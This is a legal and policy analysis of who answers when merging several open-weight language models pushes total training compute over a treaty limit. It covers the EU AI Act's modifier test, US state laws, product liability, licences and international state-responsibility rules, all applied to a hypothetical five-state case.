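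One objection to any summed count is that it would catch harmless merges, though how many depends on how the compute is added up. In early 2024, merges of two or three Mistral-7B variants were common at the top of a public leaderboard, according to tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026), and their makers needed only a short configuration file. If every run counts once, few such merges would come near 10^24 FLOP. By the six-operations rule, a model with 7 billion weights reaches that figure only after about 24 trillion tokens, and light post-training adds very little. Adding the parents' totals would catch many more, since merging three variants of a 7-billion-weight model trained on just 8 trillion tokens would pass the limit. The objection is stronger for merges of older models that used more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, because even a trivial merge of those would exceed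 the limit. Under the EU threshold, a provider can argue that its model lacks the high-impact capabilities that the Act presumes, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. A limit would instead need an exemption, which the draft would let the technical body grant for activities it considers safe.

### What the assembler needs to know

To add up the compute, an assembler needs to know every training run behind every parent, how much compute each run used, and which runs the parents have in common. A mistake about any of these can change the answer. In the five-state case, an assembler who did not know that the parents share a base model would get 2.67×10^24 FLOP instead of 1.07×10^24. One who relied on a published estimate for pre-training alone would get 8×10^23 and conclude that the merge was within the limit.

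The Commission describes two ways to estimate the compute used in a training run. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One model in the annex took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed, or about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The second, the six-operations rule, multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Anyone can read the number of weights from the released files, but the files do not normally record how many training tokens the developer used.

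The number of weights alone is a poor guide to training compute. One model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took nearly twice as much compute because it had about seventy times as many tokens per weight. An assembler who inferred a parent's compute from its size could be wrong by a similar factor.

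The rules also count operations differently. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the count would be the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number at 16-bit precision. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit run of 6×10^23 operations would be 6×10^23 FLOP in the EU but 1.2×10^24 under the draft. An assembler would therefore also need to know the precision of each run before comparing its total with the draft's limit.

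The Commission's annex offers no default figure for a merge when a developer has not disclosed a parent model's compute. The provider of the merged model may choose any estimation method but must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines do have a default for deciding when someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider. According to BioDiritto, if the original model's compute is unknown and impossible to estimate, that test uses one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. These defaults would work badly for a merge because a model without systemic risk may have used anything up to 10^25 FLOP, so entering 10^23 for an undisclosed parent could understate its compute almost a hundredfold.

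Under the draft agreement, the technical body would have most of the compute figures, because the home states had to report all four runs in the five-state case. It would take more than twenty unreported runs, each at the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP, to push state A's base model over the limit. Article IV provides for the technical body to share information about declared runs with the United States and China, but not with an assembler in state E. The technical body could therefore add up the merged model's training compute when the assembler could not, but only if it knew that the model existed and which parent models had gone into it.

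## When does the person who merges answer as the developer?

Someone who merges models may know exactly how much compute went into the result and still not know whether the law treats them as its developer. The EU places the duties on a model's "provider", and the European Commission's test for when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider suits fine-tuning better than merging. California and New York place the duties on whoever trained the model, which excludes almost everyone who merges models.

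### The EU test for modifiers

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free and the uploader is outside the EU. But the supply must be part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's merge may fall outside the Act.

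The Act does not specify when someone who changes another provider's model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. State A's base model took 8×10^23 FLOP to train, so the threshold is about 2.7×10^23 FLOP. The developers in B, C and D each used 9×10^22 FLOP, or 11% of the base model's compute, so by this criterion none of them becomes a provider. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed it for now.

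Some commentary, such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes an earlier version of the test. The guide gives figures from a consultation draft published the same week in April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). That draft proposed fixed thresholds of 3×10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3×10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The final guidelines use fixed thresholds only when a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, and the lower threshold is now about ten times higher.

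The draft also had a condition that matters more for merging. If the original model's compute was below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total including the modification was above it, the modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties, but only if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model for systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, approved of the condition because it stopped companies from avoiding these duties by splitting development among several actors. The section on modifiers in the final version leaves the condition out.

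This omission could matter if every number in the five-state case were ten times larger. Each parent would then have 8.9×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, and the merged model would have 1.07×10^25, above it. If the developers in B, C and D had instead trained one model in turn, the last developer would have crossed the threshold and, under the draft, could have had to meet the systemic-risk duties. It is less clear whether the draft would have covered the merge, because it added the compute used for the modification, and merging uses almost none. The final section on modifiers covers only original models that already have systemic risk.

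### Is a merged model a modification or a new model?

On one reading, a merge is a modification, and only the compute used for merging counts. Averaging three models with 20 billion weights each takes about 6×10^10 operations. The threshold, a third of one parent's compute, is about 3×10^23 FLOP, roughly five trillion times as much. Even a search for the best merging recipe on the scale of Sakana's, at an estimated 7×10^19 FLOP, would use less than a thousandth of that.

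On the other reading, the merged model is a new model whose compute includes that of its parents. Nobody else developed that combination of weights or put it on the market, so the assembler is its only possible provider. The Commission's rule on counting compute gives this reading some support by referring to a model "created by combining model weights", as does the Act's preamble, which accepts that people can modify models "into new models". There is also an analogy with distillation, since Hacker and Holweg treat a distilled model as new even when it behaves much like its teacher, though distillation involves training and merging does not.

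The rule on counting compute is weaker support than it looks, because it also covers anyone who starts training from existing weights, including every fine-tuner. If the compute behind those weights counted towards the modification, every fine-tune would count as using more than 100% of the original model's compute and would cross the one-third threshold, which the European Commission expects few to reach. The rule makes more sense as a way to measure the finished model's total compute, leaving the modifier test to determine who its provider is. The Commission also lists merging among the techniques a provider may use to develop a model, and refers to the modifier test for changes by anyone else.

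The text therefore supports the first reading better, at least where the parents share an ancestor. But an assembler who stays below the one-third compute threshold may still be a provider. The guidelines treat the threshold only as an indicator of significant change, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the whole test. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that some modifications change a model's risks substantially with little compute. Hacker and Holweg would make the modifier a provider whenever a structured check found major new risks, regardless of compute. They note that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways.

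A merge could therefore meet the test of significant change with almost no compute, but whether it does can depend on which parent it is compared with. Sakana's merge was better at Japanese mathematics than any of its parents, while TNG's R1T2 was much better at mathematics than one parent and much worse than another. The guidelines refer to "the original model" in the singular and do not explain how to choose among several parents. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue more broadly that the Act assumes a largely linear chain from model to system to user, although companies now combine several models in one product.

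The choice of original model would also matter under a compromise between the two readings. One could count the parents' training as part of the modification, except for any training already in the original model. The guidelines do not provide for this, but the calculation shows how much depends on the choice:

| Model treated as the original | Its compute (FLOP) | Parents' training not already in it (FLOP) | Share of the original's compute |
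| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A's base model | 8×10^23 | 2.7×10^23 | 34% |
| One of the three post-trained models | 8.9×10^23 | 1.8×10^23 | 20% |
| One parent in the variant trained from scratch | 4×10^23 | 8×10^23 | 200% |

In the basic case, state A's model is the most natural choice of original because all three parents descend from it. With that choice, the merge is barely over the one-third line, and an ordinary estimating error could put it on either side. By the compute criterion alone, the developer of state A's model also remains the provider of the models from B, C and D. In the variant, the three models are unrelated, and there is no reason to call any one of them the original. The second reading is much stronger there, and the assembler would probably be the provider.

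An assembler might also become the provider by putting its own name on the model. The law firm Orrick infers this in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) from the Commission's general guide to product rules. Hacker and Holweg reach the same result by analogy with the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and add that an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid it. TNG put its own name in R1T2's full title and Sakana called its model EvoLLM-JP, but it would be strange if that difference made only TNG a provider.

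### Could an assembler meet the duties?

If the merge is a modification that makes the assembler a provider, the ordinary duties are light. The assembler must document the modification, have a copyright policy for any data used in it, and publish a summary of that data. For a plain average of weights, the documentation would mainly list the parent models and explain how they were combined, and there would be no new training data to summarise.

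If the merged model is new, the provider must document all of it, including the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. An assembler who only downloaded the weights has none of these records, and the upstream developers may not have them in the required form either. The European Commission says the Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from drawing up technical documentation. These providers must still publish a summary of their training data, which the assembler could reuse. But a developer who never placed a parent model on the EU market doesn't have to publish one, so the summary might not exist.

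The person who merges the models can also use the open-source exemption if the licence qualifies. The exemption removes most documentation duties, but the copyright policy and training summary are still required. Under the guidelines, a licence limited to research use does not qualify, so Sakana's main model, released under Microsoft's research licence, would not be exempt. Its sister model, released under Apache 2.0, could be. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

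Systemic-risk duties include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft. An assembler can test a merged model without its training data, so the main obstacle is probably money. Protecting the weights achieves little if the parent models are public and anyone can repeat the merge. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. An assembler could cross it in an afternoon, whereas the drafters assumed that developers plan large training runs well in advance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

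The guidelines do not cover liability for harm, which someone who merges models may also face. Hacker and Holweg explain that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. A modifier is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. This defence would rarely help someone who averages weights, because averaging can change every weight in the model. It might help TNG more, which replaced only the experts in its first Chimera.

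### Who is a developer in California and New York?

California's SB 53 imposes duties on a "frontier developer". According to the bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. An assembler who only averages weights has not trained a model and has used almost no computing power. Even if the merged model counted as a frontier model because of its parents' compute, the assembler would probably not be its frontier developer. The words "initiated the training" could cover someone who commissioned the parents, but not someone who only downloaded them.

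Revenue affects a person's duties only if they are a frontier developer. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Most assemblers could easily meet the duties of a smaller developer if the law applied to them.

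New York's RAISE Act leads to a similar result. Under the Act, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model (Pozza, Scott and White, *The RAISE Act*, 2026). Companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Merging is not clearly any of these activities, because it produces a new set of weights, but the person who merges still has not trained a model. This year's amendment made revenue, instead of compute, the test for a "large" developer (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

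California's legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and might require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether people can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both the prediction and the verification would be hard for a merged model if the compute used for its parent models is unpublished.

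### Should the assembler answer under a compute limit?

Suppose an agreement used a summed count, so that the five-state merge broke the limit. The assembler in E made the last deliberate choice, and could have stayed within the limit by merging only two of the models. In the basic version, nobody else knew about the combination. If the assembler publishes the model, investigators also have an account and a set of files to start from.

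Who can prevent the breach most cheaply also matters. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to justify duties on original developers, since one company can act at the source more cheaply than a thousand can downstream. For merging, the principle partly supports placing duties on the assembler instead. Fifty compatible open-weight models allow 19,600 possible merges of three, and no upstream developer could check them all, whereas the assembler has to check only one. But the upstream developers know how much compute they used, and each could publish that figure once for everyone.

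Hacker and Holweg would divide liability for harm by testing the models. If the original model does not produce the harmful output, the modifier alone is liable, and if both contributed, they may be liable together. This test does not work for a compute limit, because every training run adds to the total that breaches it. Dividing responsibility by contribution would place most of it on state A's developer, who had followed the rules. The case against the assembler therefore has to rest on their choice to merge the models and on what they could have found out.

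An assembler may not know the parents' compute. The April draft dealt with a similar problem by asking what the modifier could reasonably be expected to know. A compute limit could go further and require a check before publication:

1. List every parent and every earlier model from which it descends.
2. Find the recorded compute for each training run.
3. Add up the runs, counting each one once.
4. If the total is over the limit or a figure is missing, ask the authorities before publishing.

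The duty would be reasonable only if assemblers could get the compute figures. The draft agreement's technical body would have them for reported runs, but the agreement would need to let assemblers query them. Merging software could then do much of the checking automatically, since the assembler already has to tell it which models to combine. Assemblers should be responsible for an error if they skipped the check, but not if they relied on a false official figure. A strict rule would block some harmless merges of older models whose compute nobody recorded.

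Anonymous assemblers are harder to deal with, because an account name may be all that anyone knows about them. Platforms that host models could help by refusing any merged model uploaded without a list of its parents and a compute total. Meyers and colleagues argue that the AI Act barely considers these platforms, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. Requiring this would create a new duty, since the EU guidelines treat the person who uploads a model, not the platform, as the provider. It would not affect someone who shared the files directly or kept the model private.

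Many assemblers could not pay a large fine. Authorities could still order them to take the model down, and a state could make deliberate evasion a crime. Neither would remove copies that others had already downloaded, so penalties after publication are a poor substitute for the check.

If state E is outside the agreement, the agreement does not require its government to apply the limit. The EU regulates foreign providers through access to its market, and the agreement's members could similarly ban merged models that had not passed the check. That would put pressure on a company that wanted customers in those countries, but not on a group that wanted the model for its own use. In that case, of the people in the chain, the members could directly regulate only the developers who released the parents.

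## When do the developers who released the weights answer?

The developers in A, B, C and D did nothing that the limits forbid. Each reported its training run, got the inspectors' approval and published the result. No rule in the draft agreement makes them responsible for a later merge. Any case against them has to rest on what they knew or could foresee, on how they designed their models, or on the release itself, which they cannot take back.

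### What the developers could have known

Causation does little to distinguish the developers from one another. The three post-trained models from developers in B, C and D each contributed only about 8% of the compute, but the merge would have stayed just under the limit if any one of them had been left out.

What each developer could have known differs more. Suppose they released their models in alphabetical order of their states and published their compute figures.

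| Developer, in order of release | Compute of own run | Total if someone merged all the models then public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8×10^23 | No merge possible yet |
| B | 9×10^22 | 8.9×10^23 |
| C | 9×10^22 | 9.8×10^23 |
| D | 9×10^22 | 1.07×10^24 |

Only the developer in D could have worked out, by adding four published numbers, that its release would make it possible for a merge to exceed the limit. The developer in A could see only that it had left little room. Its base model used four fifths of the limit, so adding three post-trained descendants of this size is enough to exceed it. If the base model had used 2×10^23 FLOP, exceeding the limit would have required nine descendants.

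Knowing that such a merge is possible is still a weak ground for responsibility. Anyone who releases a popular model can expect people to merge it, but can rarely tell who will merge it with what. The team behind Shisa Gamma learned of Sakana's merge only afterwards. If foreseeing a merge were enough, the developer in D would have to hold back a lawful model because two strangers had published theirs first. But if that developer knew that a particular assembler needed its model to complete a merge above the limit, and released it for that purpose, a national law could reasonably treat the release as helping to break the limit.

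Compatibility is weak evidence of intent, because post-training normally leaves a model's architecture unchanged. The DeepSeek models that TNG merged were compatible in this way, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek intended people to merge them. Stronger evidence would be a developer publishing a merging recipe with its weights, or training a model for one skill and telling users which other models to combine it with. Even then, the developer could be innocent if it had no reason to think the total would exceed the limit.

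### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the original provider continuing duties, but only for its own model. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf. Throughout that time, the provider must keep the documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. Changes by someone else come under the separate test for modifiers. The developer in A therefore does not appear to have a duty to track what an assembler makes from its model.

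Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier who uses more than a third of the original compute takes on duties of its own, because the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This suggests, though the guidelines do not say so, that such a provider should consider smaller modifications before release, including merges, which use almost no compute. This has no practical effect in the five-state case, because the base model's training compute is less than a twelfth of the systemic-risk threshold.

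Below that threshold, the open-source exemption exempts developers from most documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence that banned merging would restrict the right to modify, so the developer would probably lose the exemption. The guidelines accept proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk, but a ban on combining weights would be hard to describe as one.

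A developer outside the EU can also try to keep its model out of the EU market. If it supplies the model abroad and another company builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the Commission would normally treat the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the model's use in products meant for the EU, the company that sells the product becomes the model's provider instead. TNG's advice that EU users of R1T2 check their own compliance would hardly have been clear enough to exclude the EU.

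The rule on excluding the EU market covers models built into AI systems and does not mention merging. If the merged model is new, the assembler is its provider, so the exclusion changes little. If the merge is a minor modification, the exclusion would probably pass the duties to whoever brings the resulting system to the EU. An exclusion in the licence would conflict with the conditions for the open-source exemption, which require free use and distribution. A developer who stays out of the EU market doesn't need that exemption, but the company that becomes the provider in its place might.

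Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, besides fining providers, the Commission has been able to restrict access to models since 2 August. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also request that a provider recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a recall would remove the provider's copy from a public repository but would not affect copies already downloaded, including any that an assembler had.

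### Product liability for a parent model

Liability for harm is a separate question from breach of a compute limit, because a merged model could injure someone while far below the limit. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes the manufacturers of defective products, including software, liable without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It compensates only certain kinds of damage, so nobody could claim under it merely because a merge exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

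An upstream developer might be liable as the maker of a defective component, which can be any item, tangible or not, that a manufacturer integrates into its product. R1's experts fit this definition well in TNG's first Chimera, which contains them unaltered. The parents of an averaged model fit less well because its weights no longer match those of any parent, although the assembler did put the parents into it. If a court accepted that a parent was a component, and its defect made the merged model defective, the injured person could claim the full amount from either the assembler or the upstream developer. But the upstream developer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the merged model. That defence should cover developers whose models are dangerous only in combination.

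A court could instead treat the merge as a substantial modification of a parent model. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after its product reached the market. The defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which EU law defines to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An open licence expressly authorises everyone to modify the model. On a literal reading, the developer in A could therefore be liable for defects that any assembler introduced.

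That reading probably goes too far. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. Its example of consent is a smart appliance maker agreeing to let another company supply updates, a much closer relationship than a general permission to strangers. However, an open licence gives permission, which is more than failing to prohibit. No court can have ruled on this under the new rules, which do not apply until next week.

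The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in the software, but the software's maker cannot. If a university laboratory in B released its model without any commercial purpose and the assembler in E sold the merged model in the EU, the assembler could be liable for a defect that came entirely from the laboratory's model. A company in A that released weights free of charge to attract paying customers for its other services would have a weaker claim to the exclusion, because supply can be commercial even when it is free.

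The preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, but many developers release only weights, so it is uncertain whether the exclusion covers weights. This should rarely matter to a non-commercial developer, because another rule protects manufacturers who never placed their product on the market, and only commercial supply counts as placing it on the market.

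### Negligence and later acts by other people

National negligence law can cover harms that the directive does not, such as defamation, and people who do not count as manufacturers, but the claimant usually has to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg argue that the developer of a general-purpose model may be liable for failing to warn about foreseeable alteration and misuse, or to build in safeguards against them. They cite a 1995 Ohio decision, which held that a product can be defective if its manufacturer failed to design against a foreseeable misuse, though manufacturers are not responsible for every misuse.

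For a merged model, much depends on what the developer had to foresee. The developer in A could easily foresee that someone would merge descendants of its model and, from published figures, that a merge might exceed the compute limit. But negligence concerns harm, so a claimant would need to show that the developer should have foreseen a dangerous result and could have done something reasonable about it. Experiments so far give developers little reason to expect that merging will greatly increase general ability. A developer would be in a much weaker position if its own tests had shown that a merge with a well-known public model restored a dangerous ability.

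Hacker and Holweg's list of modifications, which ranges from changed prompts to distillation, does not include merging, but their test for dividing liability can be extended to a model merged from several parent models. The developer of a parent model would then share liability only if that model showed the same fault as the merged one. Open weights make the comparison easier because a claimant's expert can download and run every parent model.

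A developer's duties may also grow after release. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act once it knew that autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to generative AI. Unlike Google, which could change its own service, the developer in A cannot change a merged model on somebody else's computer. If it learned of a dangerous merge, it could still warn users, correct its documentation, ask the hosting platform to remove the merged model, and withhold further releases. A court could fault it for doing none of these, but not for failing to recall copies it cannot reach.

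Staying below the compute limit would not by itself show that a developer had taken care, because the limit restricts how much computing goes into a model but does not require the developer to test it. Breaching the limit would not automatically give victims a claim either. In some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, people can claim damages for the breach of a statute that protects individual interests, and Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act qualifies. Whether a national law implementing a compute limit would also qualify would depend on its purpose, and a law meant only to protect the public as a whole might not. Even if it did, the claim would be against whoever broke the limit, and the upstream developers in the five-state case had kept to it.

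### What a licence can and cannot do

Most open-weight licences do little to restrict how people use a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85% stated a licence, and 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

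Open-source licences usually state that the developer provides the model as is and accepts no liability. Under the European Union's directive, such a term has no effect against an injured person, but it may affect who bears the cost in the end. A manufacturer that has paid a victim can normally try to recover the money from another liable company. It cannot recover the money from the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a small business when it released the component and the manufacturer had agreed by contract not to pursue it. A small developer in C could therefore benefit from a waiver in its licence, provided that downloading the model under that licence counts as a contract.

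Restrictions on use have a weaker legal basis than their wording suggests. An open-source licence grants permission under copyright, but Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright protects model weights, because it requires a human author. A use policy could instead bind people by contract, but only if they agree to it or at least have proper notice of it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A developer's permissive licence can also contradict its use policy. Alibaba, for example, released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use them, and published a separate usage policy that the model cards do not mention.

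Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence banned military use. A developer that does not know who downloaded its weights can hardly monitor what they do with them.

Merging several parents can make it impossible to comply with all their licences. Suppose the developer in B uses a copyleft licence, which requires modified versions to carry the same terms with no added restrictions, and the developer in C requires every later version to carry a ban on certain uses. If both licences extend to merged models, the assembler cannot publish the merge without violating one of them. It is uncertain whether they do, because these licences were written for software and it is unclear which models count as derived from which. DeepSeek's distilled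 models show a milder form of the problem, since they come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models they were built on. Sakana avoided a conflict by putting its whole merge under the strictest parent's licence.

Suppose the developer in A added a license clause that prohibited merges above 10^24 FLOP. If the clause was valid, the developer could sue an assembler who ignored it and could cite it as evidence of care. The clause would not bind a government or move a legal duty from one person to another. An assembler also could not tell whether it was complying without the compute figures for the other parent models. A requirement to name every parent would be more useful, because it would give regulators a list of models to start from whenever an assembler complied. It would also be easier to reconcile with the AI Act's open-source exemption, which allows terms on attribution.

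### Is releasing the weights enough?

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each person should answer for the decisions they control. Model developers control training, testing and release, while the companies that build products control what the model can access and do. He compares this with Drupal, whose developers are responsible for how they handle reports of security flaws but not for a fraudulent website built with their code. On this view, the four upstream developers should answer for poor testing or misleading documentation, and the assembler for the merge.

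Control is harder to assign for a compute total than for a website, because none of the upstream developers controlled the total and the assembler had no control over the runs that made it up. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop, warns that responsibility can go unassigned when so many people are involved. It assigns safeguards to developers, those who adapt models, hosting services and application builders. The developers in B, C and D have two of these roles, since they adapt one model and supply another.

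Özcan and colleagues put more weight on the fact that release has "no undo button". People can strip out a model's safeguards cheaply, and even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident during further training. Developers therefore have little real control after release and need to impose any conditions before it. The developer in A has to do this before anyone in B, C or D has started work, so it cannot test merges with models that do not yet exist.

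Buytaert also accepts that release can be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. The two sides differ mainly over the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would allow the release of advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

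State A's model would probably pass Buytaert's test today, because DeepSeek-R1 used about five times as much compute and its weights are already public. That might change if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the estimate MIRI cites, because new models trained with 8×10^23 FLOP would then match R1 in about a year and a half. Blocking A's release would also achieve less if similar base models were available elsewhere.

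*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes graded release as a middle course, with stricter conditions for more capable models and eventually access only for verified users in the most dangerous cases. It describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 and trained a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and released it. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. A developer could extend this method to merging by combining its model with the most suitable public models to try to make it dangerous. The result would help determine how widely the developer could release the weights.

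In the five-state case, graded release would probably let all four developers publish, because their models are small by current standards and merging them would be unlikely to add much general ability. But the merged model would still exceed the compute limit if the compute used for each model is added together. Graded release would not prevent this, because its risk test measures what a model can do, not how many operations went into it. Restricting downloads to verified users would help more with the compute limit, since the developer would know who had the weights, but only until one user passed them on.

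A compute limit therefore needs its own condition for release. The most useful one is also easy to meet, requiring developers to publish the ancestry and compute figures that an assembler needs for its check. A developer that published accurate figures should not answer for a stranger's breach. One that withheld or understated them should share responsibility if that led an assembler over the limit. No existing compute rule divides responsibility this way, but doing so would punish upstream developers for something they control.

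### Is the base model's developer different?

The developer in A has a larger presence in the merged weights than even its three-quarters share of the compute suggests. If θ_A is the base model and τ_B, τ_C and τ_D are the changes made by the three later developers, a plain average gives

θ_merged = θ_A + (τ_B + τ_C + τ_D)/3.

The merge keeps the base model in full and each later change at one third of its strength. A flaw that all three parents inherited from A's base model is therefore likely to survive, while a flaw that one developer added may become weaker. This is only a tendency, because a model's behaviour does not change in strict proportion to its weights. The developer in A therefore has more reason than the others to worry about claims for harm. It is also the only one of the four with provider duties under the AI Act's compute criterion.

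None of this makes the developer in A more to blame for exceeding the limit. It released its model first, when there was nothing to merge it with, and it had no say in what the others did. The developer in D contributed far less compute but could have known far more about the total. It makes sense to give base developers heavier duties before release, such as more thorough testing and a permanent public record of their compute, because every descendant model depends on their work. Responsibility for the breach should depend on what each developer knew and whether it told others the truth.

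In the variant without a base model, three unrelated developers each supply a third of the compute. None of them could expect a plain average of their models to work, let alone foresee that someone would publish one. The case for holding upstream developers responsible is weakest in this variant, unless they had agreed in advance to make their models compatible.

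## When does a state answer for models trained or merged on its territory?

In the five-state case, the four developers and the assembler are all private, but the draft agreement binds only states. The merge therefore violates the agreement only if a government has broken its obligations, and governments are not responsible for everything people do on their territory.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, which can be a failure to act, is attributable to the state (legally counts as its own) and breaches one of its international obligations. Those obligations come from treaties and custom, so the Commission's articles cannot settle whether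 merging is allowed.

Under the draft agreement, the first question is whether the compute limit has been breached. If compute is counted per run, which is the better reading of the draft, all four training runs are lawful, and merging their weights by plain averaging is not a training run. No state has breached the limit in that case, however closely it worked with the people involved. The analysis below therefore assumes that the parties have adopted a summed count that includes every run once, so the merged model's total of 1.07×10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit.

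### When private conduct counts as the state's own

A state always answers for its organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces (Article 4). If state B's defence ministry had post-trained the model from B, the training would be an act of B. State ownership alone does not make an institution's conduct an act of the state. One parent of Sakana's merge came from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a public university. Its training would be an act of China only if the university counted as an organ of the state, the laboratory was exercising governmental authority, or the government had directed the work. Teaching a model mathematics does not seem to be an exercise of governmental authority.

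Article 8 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2001), covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has read "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that the United States would be responsible for abuses by the contra rebels only if it had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Financing, training and equipping the contras and helping to select their targets was not enough.

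The Court kept to that test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the evidence did not show that Serbia had given instructions for the Srebrenica massacre or had effective control over it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test, which required only that a state have overall control of an armed group. The Court rejected the looser test for state responsibility because it stretched the link between a state and other people's conduct too far.

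Funding a laboratory is therefore usually far from enough to make the laboratory's conduct an act of the state. Suppose state B pays its developer's whole computing bill and supplies the chips, and the developer secretly trains beyond the post-training limit. The overrun is not B's act unless B ordered it or effectively controlled that run. The later merge in E is even harder to attribute to B, because B would have to have directed the merge itself. A licence is a weaker basis for attribution than funding because it only permits the training. But the grant and the licence are B's own acts, and either could breach one of B's duties. Similarly, in 1986 the Court did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, but found that it had violated Nicaragua's rights by arming and training them.

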